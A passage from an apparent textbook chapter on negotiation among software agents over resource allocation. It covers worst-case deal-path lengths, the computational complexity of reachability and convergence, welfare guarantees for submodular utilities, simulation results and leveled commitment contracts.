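Without payments, no deal lowers anyone's utility, and each deal raises the utility of at least one agent. There are 2ᵐ possible bundles, so each agent's utility can rise at most 2ᵐ − 1 times, and n agents can have at most n(2ᵐ − 1) rises in total. The number of deals must be smaller than this, because reaching it would require every agent to value all bundles differently and each deal to benefit only one agent. But every deal changes the bundles of at least two agents, and if they value all bundles differently, all of those agents must gain.

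With 0-1 utilities, an item moves only from an agent that has no use for it to one that does. It then stays there, so m deals are always enough.

### A long path with no short cuts

When preferences are not additive, even the shortest sequence of individually rational one-item deals can be extremely long. Dunne proved this with a construction for two agents.

With two agents and three resources, we can picture the allocations as the corners of a cube. Each corner is a bundle agent 1 might hold, while agent 2 holds the rest. Two corners share an edge if they differ by one item, so moving along an edge is a one-item deal. With m resources, the allocations form a hypercube with 2ᵐ corners.

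Dunne uses a path along the edges in which two corners are neighbours only if one comes directly after the other. Kautz first studied such paths, known as snakes in the box, in 1958 for use in error-checking codes. Dunne chooses utilities so that total welfare is 1 at the first corner of the path, 2 at the second, and so on, and 0 everywhere off the path. From any corner on the path, the only one-item deal that raises the total leads to the next corner. Going back lowers the total by 1, leaving the path lowers it to 0, and corners beyond the next one can't be reached in one deal.

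The table shows Dunne's example with four resources.

| Agent 1 has | Agent 2 has | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| r₁ | r₂, r₃, r₄ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| r₁, r₃ | r₂, r₄ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| r₁, r₂, r₃ | r₄ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| r₂, r₃ | r₁, r₄ | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| r₂, r₃, r₄ | r₁ | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| r₂, r₄ | r₁, r₃ | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| r₁, r₂, r₄ | r₃ | 4 | 4 | 8 |

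Only r₁, r₂ and r₄ end up with a different agent, and one cluster deal could move all three. With individually rational one-item deals, the agents need seven steps. Along the way, r₁ changes hands three times, and r₃ goes to agent 1 and back.

Trading always reaches the optimum in this example. Each of the eight allocations off the path is next to one on it, so the agents cannot get stuck before they reach a total of 8. One-item deals may therefore take a long route even when they are certain to converge.

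For seven or more resources, Dunne uses a result of Abbott and Katchalski from 1991, which guarantees a path with at least

(77/256)2ᵐ − 2

deals. This is 306 deals for ten resources and 315,390 for twenty. If the agents were willing to accept losses along the way, they would never need more than one deal per resource. Sandholm had already shown in 1998 that two agents never need more than 2ᵐ − 1 individually rational one-item deals to get from one allocation to another, if they can get there at all. For ten resources, that limit is 1,023, so the longest path that Dunne guarantees is within a factor of four of it.

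The problem arises even without payments. Neither agent loses utility at any step in the table, so the agents would follow the same path if they made only cooperatively rational deals. Dunne obtains the same bound for equitable deals and for Pigou-Dalton transfers.

### When extra items never hurt

The utilities in the table are unusual because an agent can be better off with fewer items. In the fourth deal, agent 1's utility rises from 2 to 3 when it gives up r₁. But Dunne shows that paths can still be exponentially long when utilities are monotonic, meaning that an extra item never lowers an agent's utility.

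The construction gives every resource a twin. Agent 1 holds each resource it would hold on the original path, and the twin of each resource it would not. It therefore always has exactly half of the items, except in the middle of an exchange, when it has one more. Monotonicity limits how an agent can value two bundles only when one contains the other. Neither of two different bundles of the same size can contain the other, so the agents' valuations can be chosen to make total welfare rise along the path and nowhere else.

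Each deal on the original path becomes two, because agent 1 first receives one twin and then gives up the other. The construction also uses twice as many resources, so the number of deals grows roughly as (77/128)2^(m/2). For twenty resources, that is a little over 600 deals, far fewer than 315,390, but the number still doubles with every two resources added.

### One agent too few

Larger deals can shorten the path, but a limit that is too low by a single agent can make it very long. For any k of at least three, Dunne constructs a case in which one deal among k agents achieves what would take at least

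2^(2m/(k(k − 1))) − 1

deals among at most k − 1 agents, with the exponent rounded down. With four agents and 60 resources, one deal among all four replaces at least 1,023 deals among three. Deals between two agents cannot achieve the same result at all, however many they make.

In this case, each of the six pairs of agents has its own set of ten items, which only those two agents ever hold. At each step, one agent sits out, and each pair among the other three transfers one item from its set between its two members. These three transfers must happen at the same time, because an agent that took part in only some of its transfers would end up with a bundle that it gives a huge negative value. Two agents therefore cannot trade on their own, and three can advance only one step at a time, but all four together can reach the final allocation in a single deal.

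The necessity theorem showed that limiting the size of deals can make the optimum unreachable. Dunne's result adds that even when the agents can still reach it, doing so may take more time than they have.

### Deciding whether a path exists

Suppose a coordinator wants to know whether individually rational one-item deals can lead from the current allocation to a particular better one. The difficulty of this problem depends partly on how the agents describe their utilities. If they listed a value for every bundle, the length of the description would grow exponentially with the number of resources. A method that took time proportional to that length would count as fast, even though it would be impractical for large numbers of resources.

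Dunne, Wooldridge and Laurence (2005), in *The Complexity of Contract Negotiation*, avoid this by describing each utility function with a short program. The input has one bit for each resource, which is 1 if the resource is in the bundle and 0 otherwise. Each instruction applies "and", "or" or "not" to inputs or earlier results, and the final results give the utility as a binary number. The program has no loops, so it always finishes quickly. For example, if an agent's utility is 1 for bundles with an even number of resources and 2 for all others, its program needs only a few instructions per resource.

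Dunne and colleagues proved that with utilities in this form, deciding whether a path exists is NP-hard, even with two agents and monotonic utilities. Many NP-hard problems have solutions that are easy to check. Here the obvious solution to check is the path itself, but it may contain hundreds of thousands of deals for only twenty resources. This suggests the problem may be harder than those.

Dunne and Chevaleyre, in *Negotiation Can be as Hard as Planning*, proved that it is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. It includes every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and computer scientists generally believe that it also includes much harder ones. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. A standard example is planning in artificial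 intelligence, where a program has to find a sequence of actions that leads from one situation to another.

The path problem is in PSPACE because an algorithm can guess the path one deal at a time, storing only the current allocation and the next. A systematic search can replace this guessing and needs only moderately more memory (Savitch, 1970).

### How trading can simulate a computer

Dunne and Chevaleyre show that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE by using trades to simulate a computer. Agent 1's items represent the contents of the computer's memory. Each bit has two items, one for 0 and one for 1, and agent 1 holds the one that matches the bit's current value. Other agents hold the rest.

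One step of the computation may change many bits, but the agents can move only one item at a time. Halfway through a step, a single copy of the memory would hold a mixture of old and new values, with no record of the values already replaced. Agent 1 therefore has two copies. The agents update one copy while the other preserves the old values, then update the second to match. The memory also contains a counter that rises with each step of the computation. Welfare depends mainly on this counter, so each deal increases welfare when the deals are made in the right order.

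The agents can reach the target allocation only if the computation ends with the answer "yes". A fast method for telling which allocations trading can reach would therefore also give a fast method for solving every problem in PSPACE. The published simulation uses five agents. Dunne (2009) recalls in *Formal Properties of Argumentation and Negotiation Frameworks* that the original proof needed seven and that Chevaleyre found the simplification.

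At this stage, the measure of welfare can be any function of the whole allocation. A further step turns it into the sum of two agents' utilities. This step creates a new item, or label, for each possible location of each original item, such as "r₁ is with agent 3". The new agent 1 holds one label for each original item, and moving an original item means exchanging one label for another. Agent 1 can do this in two one-item deals if it takes the new label before giving up the old one.

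The new agent 2 has a utility of 0 whatever it holds, so a single agent with complicated preferences is enough to make the problem hard, even without many agents or conflicts between them. Agent 2's constant utility also means that payments make no difference, and Dunne and Chevaleyre note that the problem is equally hard for cooperatively rational deals. They prove the same for swap deals.

In housing markets, by contrast, deciding whether swaps can reach a given allocation is only NP-complete, because a path has at most n(n − 1)/2 swaps and can be checked quickly.

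### Why convergence is easier to check

Dunne and Chevaleyre also compare the path problem with two others. All three concern individually rational one-item deals.

| Question | Allocations given | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Can deals lead from this allocation to that one? | start and target | PSPACE-complete |
| Can deals lead from this allocation to an optimal one? | start | PSPACE-complete |
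| Do deals always end at an optimal allocation, wherever they start? | none | coNP-complete |

A "no" answer to a coNP-complete problem is easy to check. Convergence is the easiest of the three to decide, even though it concerns every path from every starting point, because one trap is enough to disprove it. A trap is a suboptimal allocation that no one-item deal improves. We can check a suspected trap by comparing it with its m(n − 1) neighbours and with one better allocation elsewhere. With three agents and twenty resources, this takes 41 comparisons.

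If the agents can start from any allocation, they could start in the trap, so there is no need to show how they would reach it. If the starting allocation is fixed, a trap matters only if the agents can reach it from there, and deciding whether they can is the same hard problem as before.

Convergence and reachability are equivalent when we consider all starting allocations together. If the agents can reach an optimal allocation from every starting allocation, they can never get stuck at a suboptimal one, so every sequence of deals must end at an optimal allocation.

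Convergence is still hard to decide, because there may be exponentially many allocations to check for traps. The proof uses a logical formula with v true-or-false variables. There are two items for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false". Agent 1 values each item at 2 and agent 2 values each at 1, so total welfare is highest, at 4v, when agent 1 has everything. The one exception is that agent 1 gets a bonus of 1 if it has exactly one item for each variable and these choices make the formula true.

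In such an allocation, agent 1's items are worth 2v + 1 and agent 2's are worth v, for a total of 3v + 1. If agent 2 passes another item to agent 1, the transfer adds 1 to the total but agent 1 loses its bonus, so the total stays the same. Passing an item the other way lowers the total, so the agents are stuck. Without the bonus, they would always continue until agent 1 had everything. Traps exist only if some choice of "true" and "false" makes the formula true, and deciding whether such a choice exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

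Agent 2's utility in this example is additive, and agent 1's would be too without the bonus. Dunne and Chevaleyre also consider utilities that are sums of values for single items and pairs of items. Deciding convergence is coNP-complete for these as well, and deciding whether the agents can reach an optimal allocation from a given start is NP-hard. The exact difficulty of the second problem remained open, partly because it was unclear whether the shortest paths can be exponentially long for such utilities.

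Dunne and Chevaleyre contrast their results with combinatorial auctions, where choosing the winning bids is "only" NP-hard. This comparison makes trading look worse than it is. An auctioneer has to choose the winning bids to run the auction, but agents can trade without predicting where trading will lead. They need only find the next one-item deal, and there are few to check. The PSPACE result matters to a coordinator who wants to steer the agents to a particular allocation, and the coNP result matters to a designer who wants to know in advance whether the agents can get stuck. The designer does not need to check this if every agent's utility is modular, since one-item deals then always converge.

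### The cost of arranging one deal

A sale between two agents and an exchange among fifty each count as one deal, although the exchange is much harder to arrange. Endriss and Maudet therefore distinguish the number of deals from the amount of communication needed to agree on each one.

Among k agents, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs that could make a bilateral deal and 2ᵏ − k − 1 groups of two or more that could make a deal. Ten agents can form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups, and twenty can form 190 pairs and more than a million groups. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of agents, while each new agent roughly doubles the number of groups.

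Each group also has many possible deals to consider. Two agents with five items each can make 1,023 different deals, 10 of which are one-item deals. Three agents with five items each can redistribute their items in more than 14 million ways. Every participant has to agree to the same redistribution and the same payments, and if one refuses, the others may have to start again.

The entries of 1 in the first table are therefore a misleading measure of effort. A sequence of one-item deals has more steps, but each step needs only two agents and one price.

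### How typical the worst cases are

All these bounds describe worst cases, and Dunne calls the utility functions that produce the long paths "highly artificial". To find the length of a typical path, we would first have to decide which utility functions are typical. Dunne left this problem open.

For additive utilities, typical sequences seem to be short. In the earlier simulation with 20 agents and 150 items, trading ended after about 320 deals, well below the limit of m(n − 1) = 2,850. A simple calculation helps explain the difference. If an item starts with a random agent and always moves to a random agent that values it more, a move usually skips several agents, and the item moves 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n times on average. For 20 agents, that is about 2.6 moves. Items in the simulation moved slightly more than twice on average, partly because many agents had no use for a given item.

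Sequences are also short if total welfare can take only a few values. Suppose three agents have whole-number utilities from 0 to 10. Their total is a whole number from 0 to 30, and each individually rational deal raises it by at least 1, so the agents can make at most 30 deals, however many resources there are. Dunne's construction therefore needs a different total for every allocation on its very long paths.

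Agents could get a similar effect by ignoring very small gains. In the base 3 example, a minimum gain of 10 per deal would reduce the longest sequence from 80 deals to 8. With unrestricted deals, the agents would end up less than 10 short of the highest total. Such a rule is realistic if each deal takes time or money to arrange.

Short paths can still be hard to find. Dunne points out that in the cases used to prove NP-hardness, the number of possible totals grows only in proportion to the number of resources, so no path is long. Deciding whether a path exists in these cases is nonetheless NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, though a method may work well on the cases that arise in practice.

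Accepting an occasional loss can also shorten a path. In the four-resource example, agent 2 could pass r₁, r₂ and r₄ to agent 1 one after another. The total would go from 1 to 2, then down to 0 and up to 8, so allowing one bad deal would shorten the path from seven steps to three. Dunne asks whether every path would stay reasonably short if the number of bad deals allowed were much smaller than the number of resources, but does not answer it.

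## How far from the optimum simple deals can stop

Agents limited to simple deals may stop at a suboptimal allocation because no permitted deal improves it. The welfare loss depends mainly on whether the items are complements or substitutes, and it can be arbitrarily large for complements. If the items are substitutes and extra items never hurt an agent, agents that trade one item at a time and can pay each other always reach at least half of the highest total welfare.

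### Complements

Suppose Ann has two skis, which are worth 1 to her as a pair and nothing apart. Bob values the pair at 1,000 and a single ski at nothing. The total value is 1, and it would be 1,000 if Bob had both skis. But if Ann passes him only one, the total falls to 0, so no price makes a one-item deal acceptable to both. Agents limited to such deals therefore stop at a thousandth of the optimum, and raising Bob's value for the pair makes this fraction as small as we like.

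A cluster deal would solve Ann and Bob's problem, but allowing larger deals does not limit the loss in general. In the earlier example, a developer has to buy plots from two owners at once. Suppose the two plots are worth 1,000 to the developer together and nothing apart, and each owner values any plot at 1. The starting allocation is worth 2 in total, and no deal between two agents raises that, so agents that can make any bilateral deal stop at 0.2% of the optimum.

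The same thing happens with any limit on the number of agents in a deal. If the limit is ten, a developer who needs plots from ten different owners never gets the full set.

In the monotonic version of the necessity theorem, agents that could not make the chosen deal lost only a tiny bonus. The developer's utility is also monotonic, since an extra plot never lowers it, but in the developer's case nearly all the possible welfare depends on one large deal.

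### Substitutes

The guarantee of one half requires that holding nothing is worth 0, that an extra item never makes an agent worse off, and that an item never adds more value to a bundle than to a subset of that bundle. Utilities that meet the last condition are called submodular. They allow items to be substitutes but not complements.

To prove the guarantee, let A be an allocation where one-item trading has stopped, and let A* be one with the highest total welfare. If an item has different holders in A and A*, moving it alone from the first holder to the second is a one-item deal. Because trading has stopped at A, the second agent would gain no more from this deal than the first would lose. The proof adds up these inequalities over all such items.

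The losses add up to at most sw(A). An agent that gave up its items one after another would lose exactly the value of its bundle. With submodular utilities, each item is worth at least as much at its turn as it was when the agent still had the full bundle. The losses from removing each item separately from the full bundle therefore add up to at most the bundle's value.

The gains add up to at least sw(A*) − sw(A). If each agent kept its bundle from A and also received copies of the items it has in A*, it would be at least as well off as in A*, because extra items never make an agent worse off. Receiving the copies together also brings an agent no more than the sum of their separate gains.

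Putting these steps together gives

sw(A*) − sw(A) ≤ total gains ≤ total losses ≤ sw(A),

and so sw(A) ≥ sw(A*)/2.

This is a special case of a result on local search that Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey published in 1978. Local search makes small improvements until none remains. In the general problem, a planner chooses elements from a set, subject to restrictions. For allocations, each element pairs an item with an agent, and the planner must choose exactly one pair for each item. A one-item deal replaces an item's pair with another pair for the same item.

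The guarantee cannot be better than half the optimum, even with two agents. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a bicycle that is the wrong size. Each values their own at 1 and the other's at 2, and a second bicycle adds no value because nobody can ride two at once.

| Allocation | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has their own bicycle. | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ann has both. | 2 | 0 | 2 |
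| Bob has both. | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| They have swapped. | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Neither one-item deal raises the total, so trading stops at exactly half the optimum.

A swap would reach the optimum here, but with three agents, even allowing every bilateral deal does not improve the guarantee. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carla have one bicycle each and can each use only one. Ann values her own at 1 and Bob's at 2, Bob values his own at 1 and Carla's at 2, and Carla values her own at 1 and Ann's at 2. Each values the third bicycle at 0. Any two of them have a combined utility of 2, and no division of their two bicycles raises this. The total therefore stays at 3, although a three-way exchange that gives each the bicycle they value at 2 would raise it to 6.

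### When items are only slight substitutes

One half is a pessimistic figure for items that barely affect each other. Suppose an item always adds at least a fraction 1 − c of what it is worth on its own, whatever else the agent has. If utilities also meet the three earlier conditions, one-item trading reaches at least

1/(1 + c)

of the highest total. For example, if an item never loses more than a fifth of its separate value, then c = 0.2 and the agents reach at least five sixths of the optimum, or about 83%.

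The proof takes more care over the imagined allocation in which agents keep their old items and also receive copies of their new ones. There, each agent has its bundle from A* plus the items it would have given up. The earlier proof counted those items as worth nothing, but they now add at least 1 − c of their separate values. If L is the sum of the losses from the refused deals, they add at least (1 − c)L in total. The refused deals then imply

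sw(A*) + (1 − c)L − sw(A) ≤ L.

Rearranging gives sw(A*) ≤ sw(A) + cL, and L is at most sw(A).

When c = 0, utilities are additive and the formula guarantees the full optimum, in line with the earlier convergence theorem. When c = 1, an item may add nothing to a bundle, as with the second bicycle, and the formula guarantees half of the optimum. The maximality theorem showed that the guarantee of an exact optimum fails as soon as one agent's utility is not modular, but a designer who knows that the items are only slight substitutes can still rely on one-item deals to come close to the optimum.

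### Stopping early to save time

As noted earlier, agents can avoid extremely long sequences of deals by ignoring very small gains. If they refuse deals that raise the total by less than some amount g, each refused deal might have added up to g, so with m items they reach at least

(sw(A*) − mg)/2.

Suppose there are 20 items, the highest possible total value is 1,000, and the agents skip deals that add less than 5. They make at most 200 deals, because each adds at least 5 and the total cannot exceed 1,000. They end with a total of at least 450. Without the minimum gain, they would be guaranteed at least 500 but could make far more deals. Choosing a suitable minimum requires a rough estimate of the highest total.

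All these guarantees depend on payments. Without them, an item worth 1 to its holder and 1,000 to someone else stays with its holder, which leaves the total value at a thousandth of the optimum.

### Why the guarantee does not cover costs

When agents trade tasks, an extra task usually makes its holder worse off, so the guarantee of one half does not apply. Suppose each of the two couriers from the earlier example can deliver its own load at a cost of 10, the other's at a cost of 1 and both at a cost of 25. The total cost starts at 20. Moving one load to the other courier raises it to 25, while swapping the loads would cut it to 2. One-item trading therefore stops at ten times the lowest cost, and scaling up the costs of 10 and 25 together makes the ratio as large as we like.

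The guarantee does apply to profit if every delivery is worth taking on. Suppose customers pay 24 for each load, and the money goes to the courier that delivers it. A courier then makes a profit of 14 from its own load, 23 from the other's, or 23 from both. The couriers start with a total profit of 28, which is 61% of the maximum of 46 they could make by swapping loads. Yet their costs are ten times the minimum, so a designer who cares about costs can't rely on a guarantee about profit.

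### Which simple deals work best in practice

Each type of deal fails badly in some cases, so worst cases are a poor guide to choosing between types. Andersson and Sandholm (1999), in *Time-Quality Tradeoffs in Reallocative Negotiation with Combinatorial Contract Types*, compared one-item, cluster, swap and multi-agent deals in experiments. Their agents were travelling salesmen who had to share out a set of places to visit and passed places to each other in return for payment.

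One-item deals led to the highest total welfare when there were many agents per task, and cluster deals did when there were few. One-item deals also led to the largest number of deals.

A likely explanation is that salesmen with long lists of places have more neighbouring stops, which are complements, like two deliveries to the same town. When each salesman has only a few stops, fewer of those stops are neighbours, and giving each place to the right salesman matters more.

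Because unrestricted deals can take impractically long to reach the optimum, the experiments tested which deals bring agents to a good allocation in limited time. The agents searched exhaustively through the possible deals of each type, so the experiments did not test whether agents could find such deals with little computation.

In related experiments by Andersson and Sandholm, agents alternated between types of deal, for instance making one-item deals for a while and then cluster deals. Mixed sequences came significantly closer to the optimum than sequences of a single type, and took less time. The best sequences used only one-item and cluster deals. Swaps and multi-agent deals quickly led to poor allocations that agents could not escape with deals of the same type.

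Deals of a given type did not always become rarer as trading went on, because one deal can make another worthwhile. Suppose a salesman who never visits a certain town takes on three stops there in a cluster deal. A fourth stop in the same town now costs him almost nothing extra, so he can profitably take it from someone else in a one-item deal. Before the cluster deal, he would have had to make a special trip for that one stop.

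These results support alternating between one-item and cluster deals in routing problems. They give less reason to leave out swaps in other problems. In the bicycle example, swapping is the only way to improve the allocation, because neither person can use a second bicycle. Such capacity limits are common, so a rule that works for salesmen who can always add another stop may not work for couriers whose vans are full.

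### A problem too large for a local optimum

In a large problem, agents may run out of time while profitable deals remain. Sandholm's five Finnish dispatch centres had 77 vehicles and 771 deliveries to make in a week. Even after several hours of negotiation, they had not reached a local optimum, let alone the cheapest possible allocation.

The number of possible deals helps explain this. With 771 deliveries and four other centres that could take each one, there are 3,084 one-item deals from any allocation. In half an hour, each centre completed 100 to 200 cycles of reading messages, bidding and announcing, and it announced at most one set of deliveries per cycle. The five centres could therefore make at most about 1,000 announcements. Each contract also changed the routes of two centres, so a centre might now accept a delivery that none would take earlier.

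Letting centres announce the same delivery again improved the results but made negotiations considerably longer. Sandholm argued that the longer negotiations were not a serious problem if the trucks kept making deliveries during them, since the centres could start work before the allocation was final.

To work out exactly what a delivery would cost, a centre would have had to find the cheapest set of routes with and without it, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The centres instead estimated the cost by adding the delivery to their existing routes or removing it, without replanning the rest. A centre might turn down a delivery that it could have fitted in cheaply by rearranging its routes, so trading could have stopped while a one-item deal that would have improved the allocation still existed.

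Larger bundles could overcome some of these obstacles, but the centres could not try every combination. In one of Sandholm's methods, a centre announced two adjacent deliveries on a route together if removing both would save sufficiently more than removing one. This directed the search towards likely complements and avoided checking hundreds of thousands of pairs.

Sandholm also considered trading whole vehicles instead of single deliveries. Trading deliveries can lead to any allocation that trading vehicles can, and to many others, so its best possible result is at least as good. But a vehicle may carry many deliveries, so trading vehicles leaves far fewer deals to examine and may be preferable when time is short.

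The cost savings mentioned earlier were relative to the centres' original routes. Nobody had computed the cheapest allocation, so we cannot tell from these savings how far the centres remained from it.

### Trade among fifty agents

When utilities are additive, the highest total is easy to compute because it comes from giving each item to the agent that values it most. The shortfall can therefore be measured in much larger simulations. In one set, 50 agents traded 250 items without payments. Each agent's value for each item was a random whole number from 1 to 250, and the items were first assigned to agents at random. The simulations covered ten sets of preferences and ten networks of each random type, with 100 starting allocations for each combination.

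Self-interested agents accepted only deals that made both participants better off. They never made one-item deals, because the giver would be worse off. Generous agents accepted any deal that raised the two participants' combined utility, even if it left them worse off. These are exactly the deals that self-interested agents would accept if they could pay each other, so the results for generous agents also apply to trade with payments.

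The table shows the final total as a percentage of the highest possible total. Agents could trade only with their neighbours in the network. In the random network, each pair of agents had an even chance of being connected. In the small-world network, a few agents had many neighbours and many others had only one.

| Network | Self-interested, swaps | Self-interested, up to two items each | Generous, one-item deals | Generous, swaps | Generous, up to two items each |
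|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone connected | 96.6 | 97.0 | 100 | 98.3 | 100 |
| Random | 94.8 | 95.0 | 98.9 | 97.1 | 98.9 |
| Small-world | 80.8 | 84.8 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 90.3 |
| Grid | 79.0 | 81.3 | 86.2 | 85.3 | 86.1 |

The convergence theorem for additive utilities guarantees the figure of 100% for generous one-item deals when everyone is connected. Self-interested agents who could trade with anyone fell only about 3% short of the possible total, even though they could not pay each other.

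Larger deals did not benefit generous agents and took much longer to find. One-item trading ended after about a second of computing time, while deals with up to three items on each side took about ten seconds. Two agents with 10 and 20 items can make 200 one-for-one swaps, but 11,815 deals in which each gives the other at most two items.

The network mattered more than the type of deal. In a grid, an item can reach a distant agent that values it highly only if each agent along the way values it more than the one before. Most agents have four neighbours, so an item tends to stop with an agent that values it more than its four neighbours do. The highest of five random values averages five sixths of the maximum, and the highest of 50 averages about 98%. Their ratio is 85%, close to the 86.2% in the simulations.

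The same calculation is a reason for caution about the high percentages. When 50 agents value an item independently, several of them are likely to value it at nearly the maximum, so the total can be close to the optimum even if the item doesn't reach the agent who values it most. Handing out the items at random would achieve about 51% of the optimum. If only one agent had a use for each item, a missing connection could waste almost all of the item's value. The simulations also do not measure how much agents lose when items are complements or substitutes, because they used additive utilities.

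### How the worst-off agent fares

The same simulations compared the utility of the worst-off agent with the highest level that any allocation could give it. When agents were self-interested, swaps left the worst-off agent with only 19.3% of that level even when everyone was connected, and deals with up to two items on each side raised this to only 20.8%. Total utility was close to its maximum in both cases, so a high total does not rule out a very poor result for one agent.

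Agents that accepted every equitable deal, meaning any deal that raised the lower of the two participants' utilities, did much better if they could make the right types of deal.

| Permitted deals | Everyone connected | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps | 24.1% | 23.6% |
| One-item deals | 78.5% | 66.2% |
| One-item deals and swaps | 99.9% | 80.2% |
| Up to two items each | 99.9% | 80.6% |

Swaps failed because they never change how many items an agent has. If 250 items are distributed at random among 50 agents, there is more than a one in four chance that at least one agent gets nothing and so can never swap. One-item deals can give that agent something, but they stop when every possible gift would leave the giver no better off than the recipient was before. A swap can then make a finer adjustment, for example by giving the poorer agent an item it values more in exchange for one it values slightly.

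Together, the two types came within 0.1% of the best possible result when everyone was connected, although no theorem guarantees this. The example of Ann, Bob and Carla's tools showed that even unrestricted bilateral deals can leave the worst-off agent with nothing when a three-way deal would help. With 250 items of widely varying value, there are many more ways to make up a shortfall than with three tools, so this probably happens much less often.

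## Agents that look ahead, take risks or hide their values

The convergence theorems assume that agents accept any deal that benefits them immediately and refuse any that does not. Real negotiators sometimes turn down a good offer because they hope for a better one, or buy something at a loss because they expect to recover the loss later. They may also hide how much an item is worth to them. Such behaviour can make the final allocation better or worse.

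### When myopia is reasonable

In the *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, Endriss considers the myopic rule reasonable for agents that are very averse to risk or cannot reason about the future. Dunne's comparison with chain letters, described earlier, illustrates the risk of accepting a loss. The later offers that would make up for it may never come, even if the other agent has described its whole plan in advance.

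An agent's computing power limits how far ahead it can look. An agent that can look k deals ahead may accept an item that becomes useful within k further deals, but it will refuse one that takes longer. With three agents and twenty resources, there are 40 possible one-item deals at each step, which gives 1,600 sequences of two deals and more than 100 million sequences of five.

These arguments are strongest for programs that deal with strangers and have many items to consider, and much weaker for a few firms that trade with each other regularly and know each other's business.

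### Waiting for a better deal

Agents that look ahead can avoid deals that would keep them from reaching the optimal allocation. In the earlier example where the highest total was 17, a myopic agent 2 might sell r₂ to agent 3, which leaves one-item trading stuck at a total of 11. If agent 2 looks one deal further, it will keep r₂, because it would gain only 2 by selling r₂ for 4, while it would gain 5 by buying r₁ for 10, which also raises the total to 17.

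Foresight can also prevent trades that myopic agents would make. Suppose a developer values either of two neighbouring plots at 2 on its own and the pair at 10. Each plot has a different owner, who values it at 1. If the parties to each sale split the gain equally, the developer buys the first plot for 1.50 and the second for 4.50, and the total value rises from 2 to 3 and then to 10. The first owner to sell gains 0.50 and the second gains 3.50. If both owners foresee this, each wants to sell last and refuses the first offer. If both keep refusing, the total stays at 2.

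Buying both plots in a single deal would give each owner a gain of 2.67 under an equal split, but an owner could still refuse in the hope that the other would sell alone first. The convergence theorem does not cover such a standoff, because its proof assumes that agents will make an improving deal if one exists. Foresight does not always cause a standoff. In the model of Gomes and Jehiel described earlier, patient agents eventually reach the highest total if they care only about their own holdings.

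### Accepting a loss first

Agents that accept temporary losses can replace a complicated deal with several simple ones. In the earlier example with totals of 7 and 8, two one-item sales can replace the cluster deal if the agents accept a loss of 1 on the first sale. The price of r₁ determines who bears that loss.

| Price of r₁ | Agent 1's immediate gain or loss | Agent 2's immediate gain or loss |
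|---|---|---|
| 4.20 | +0.20 | −1.20 |
| 3.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2.80 | −1.20 | +0.20 |

After the first sale, r₂ is worth 3 to agent 1 and 5 to agent 2, whatever price they agreed for r₁. An agent that bore the whole loss on the first sale relies on a favourable price for r₂ to recover it. Sharing the loss is safer. If r₁ sells for 3.50, any price between 3.50 and 4.50 for r₂ leaves both agents better off overall, and a price of 4 gives each a gain of 0.50.

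Larger plans may need many losing deals. With m resources, m − 1 losing deals are always enough to make any reallocation that raises the total. The agents need at most one deal per resource, and at least one of those deals must raise the total because the total ends higher than it started. Dunne asked whether a number of losing deals that grows more slowly than m would also be enough to keep every path reasonably short.

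No later paper seems to have taken up this question, but a simple example shows that the answer is no. Suppose agent 1 has m items and values each at 1, while agent 2 values the complete set at m + 1 and any smaller set at 0. For agent 2 to get the complete set, agent 1 must go from m items to 0, one at a time. Every step down except the last lowers the total value by 1, so any path includes at least m − 1 deals that lower it.

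With twenty items, the total falls from 20 to 1 before it jumps to 21, so the agents would have to accept losses of 19 along the way for a final gain of 1. Agent 1 could also hold out for better terms at the end, since the last item is worth 1 to agent 1 and 21 to agent 2. Refusing to start such a plan therefore seems more sensible than short-sighted.

Dunne also asked whether allowing one more losing deal can ever turn an exponentially long path into a short one. This example does not settle that question.

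### Contracts that allow withdrawal

Agents can take such risks more safely if they can back out for a fee. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposes contracts that set a penalty for each party as well as a price. Either party can cancel the contract by paying its penalty to the other. The level of commitment rises with the penalty, from none when the penalty is zero to binding in practice when it is very high.

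In Smith's contract net, a manager could cancel a contract without compensating the contractor, even if it had already done some of the work. This was acceptable because all the nodes worked towards a common goal. Self-interested agents could instead write a contract that specifies what happens in every possible event. But they may not foresee every event, the list of events can become extremely long, and an agent may lie about an event that only it observes. A fixed penalty for withdrawing avoids these problems because each agent can decide for itself when to withdraw.

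Suppose agent 2 buys r₁ for 4.20 and may return it for a refund minus a 0.20 penalty. If the sale of r₂ then falls through, agent 2 loses only 0.20 instead of 1.20. The right to return r₁ also limits what agent 1 can charge for r₂. Without it, agent 1 could demand nearly 5, but agent 2 would now rather return r₁ than pay more than 4.

Withdrawal rights can also make a contract possible where no binding one is. In an example adapted from Sandholm and Lesser, a client needs a job done and a builder has time for only one job. The client will later get a quote from someone else, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the builder will get another job offer, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 110. Without a contract, the client expects to pay 50 and the builder expects to earn 55, so no binding price suits both.

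They can instead agree on a price of 52.50, with a withdrawal penalty of 30 for the client and 20 for the builder. The builder has to decide first whether to withdraw. If the builder stays, the client withdraws only when the other quote is below 22.50, because the quote plus the client's penalty is then less than 52.50. This happens 22.5% of the time.

If the builder could be sure that the client would stay, any other offer above 72.50 would be worth taking. But a builder who waits may be released by the client and receive 30 as well. With another offer of b, the builder is indifferent between withdrawing and staying when

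b − 20 = 0.225 × (b + 30) + 0.775 × 52.50,

which gives b ≈ 87. The builder therefore withdraws only for offers above 87.

On average, the client pays about 45.80 instead of 50, and the builder earns about 61.70 instead of 55. The contract protects both of them against bad outside offers but leaves them free to take very good ones. Sandholm and Lesser prove that for any binding contract, some contract of this kind leaves both parties better off on average, provided that the builder's outside offers have an upper limit and the client has some chance of getting a quote below what the builder expects to earn elsewhere.

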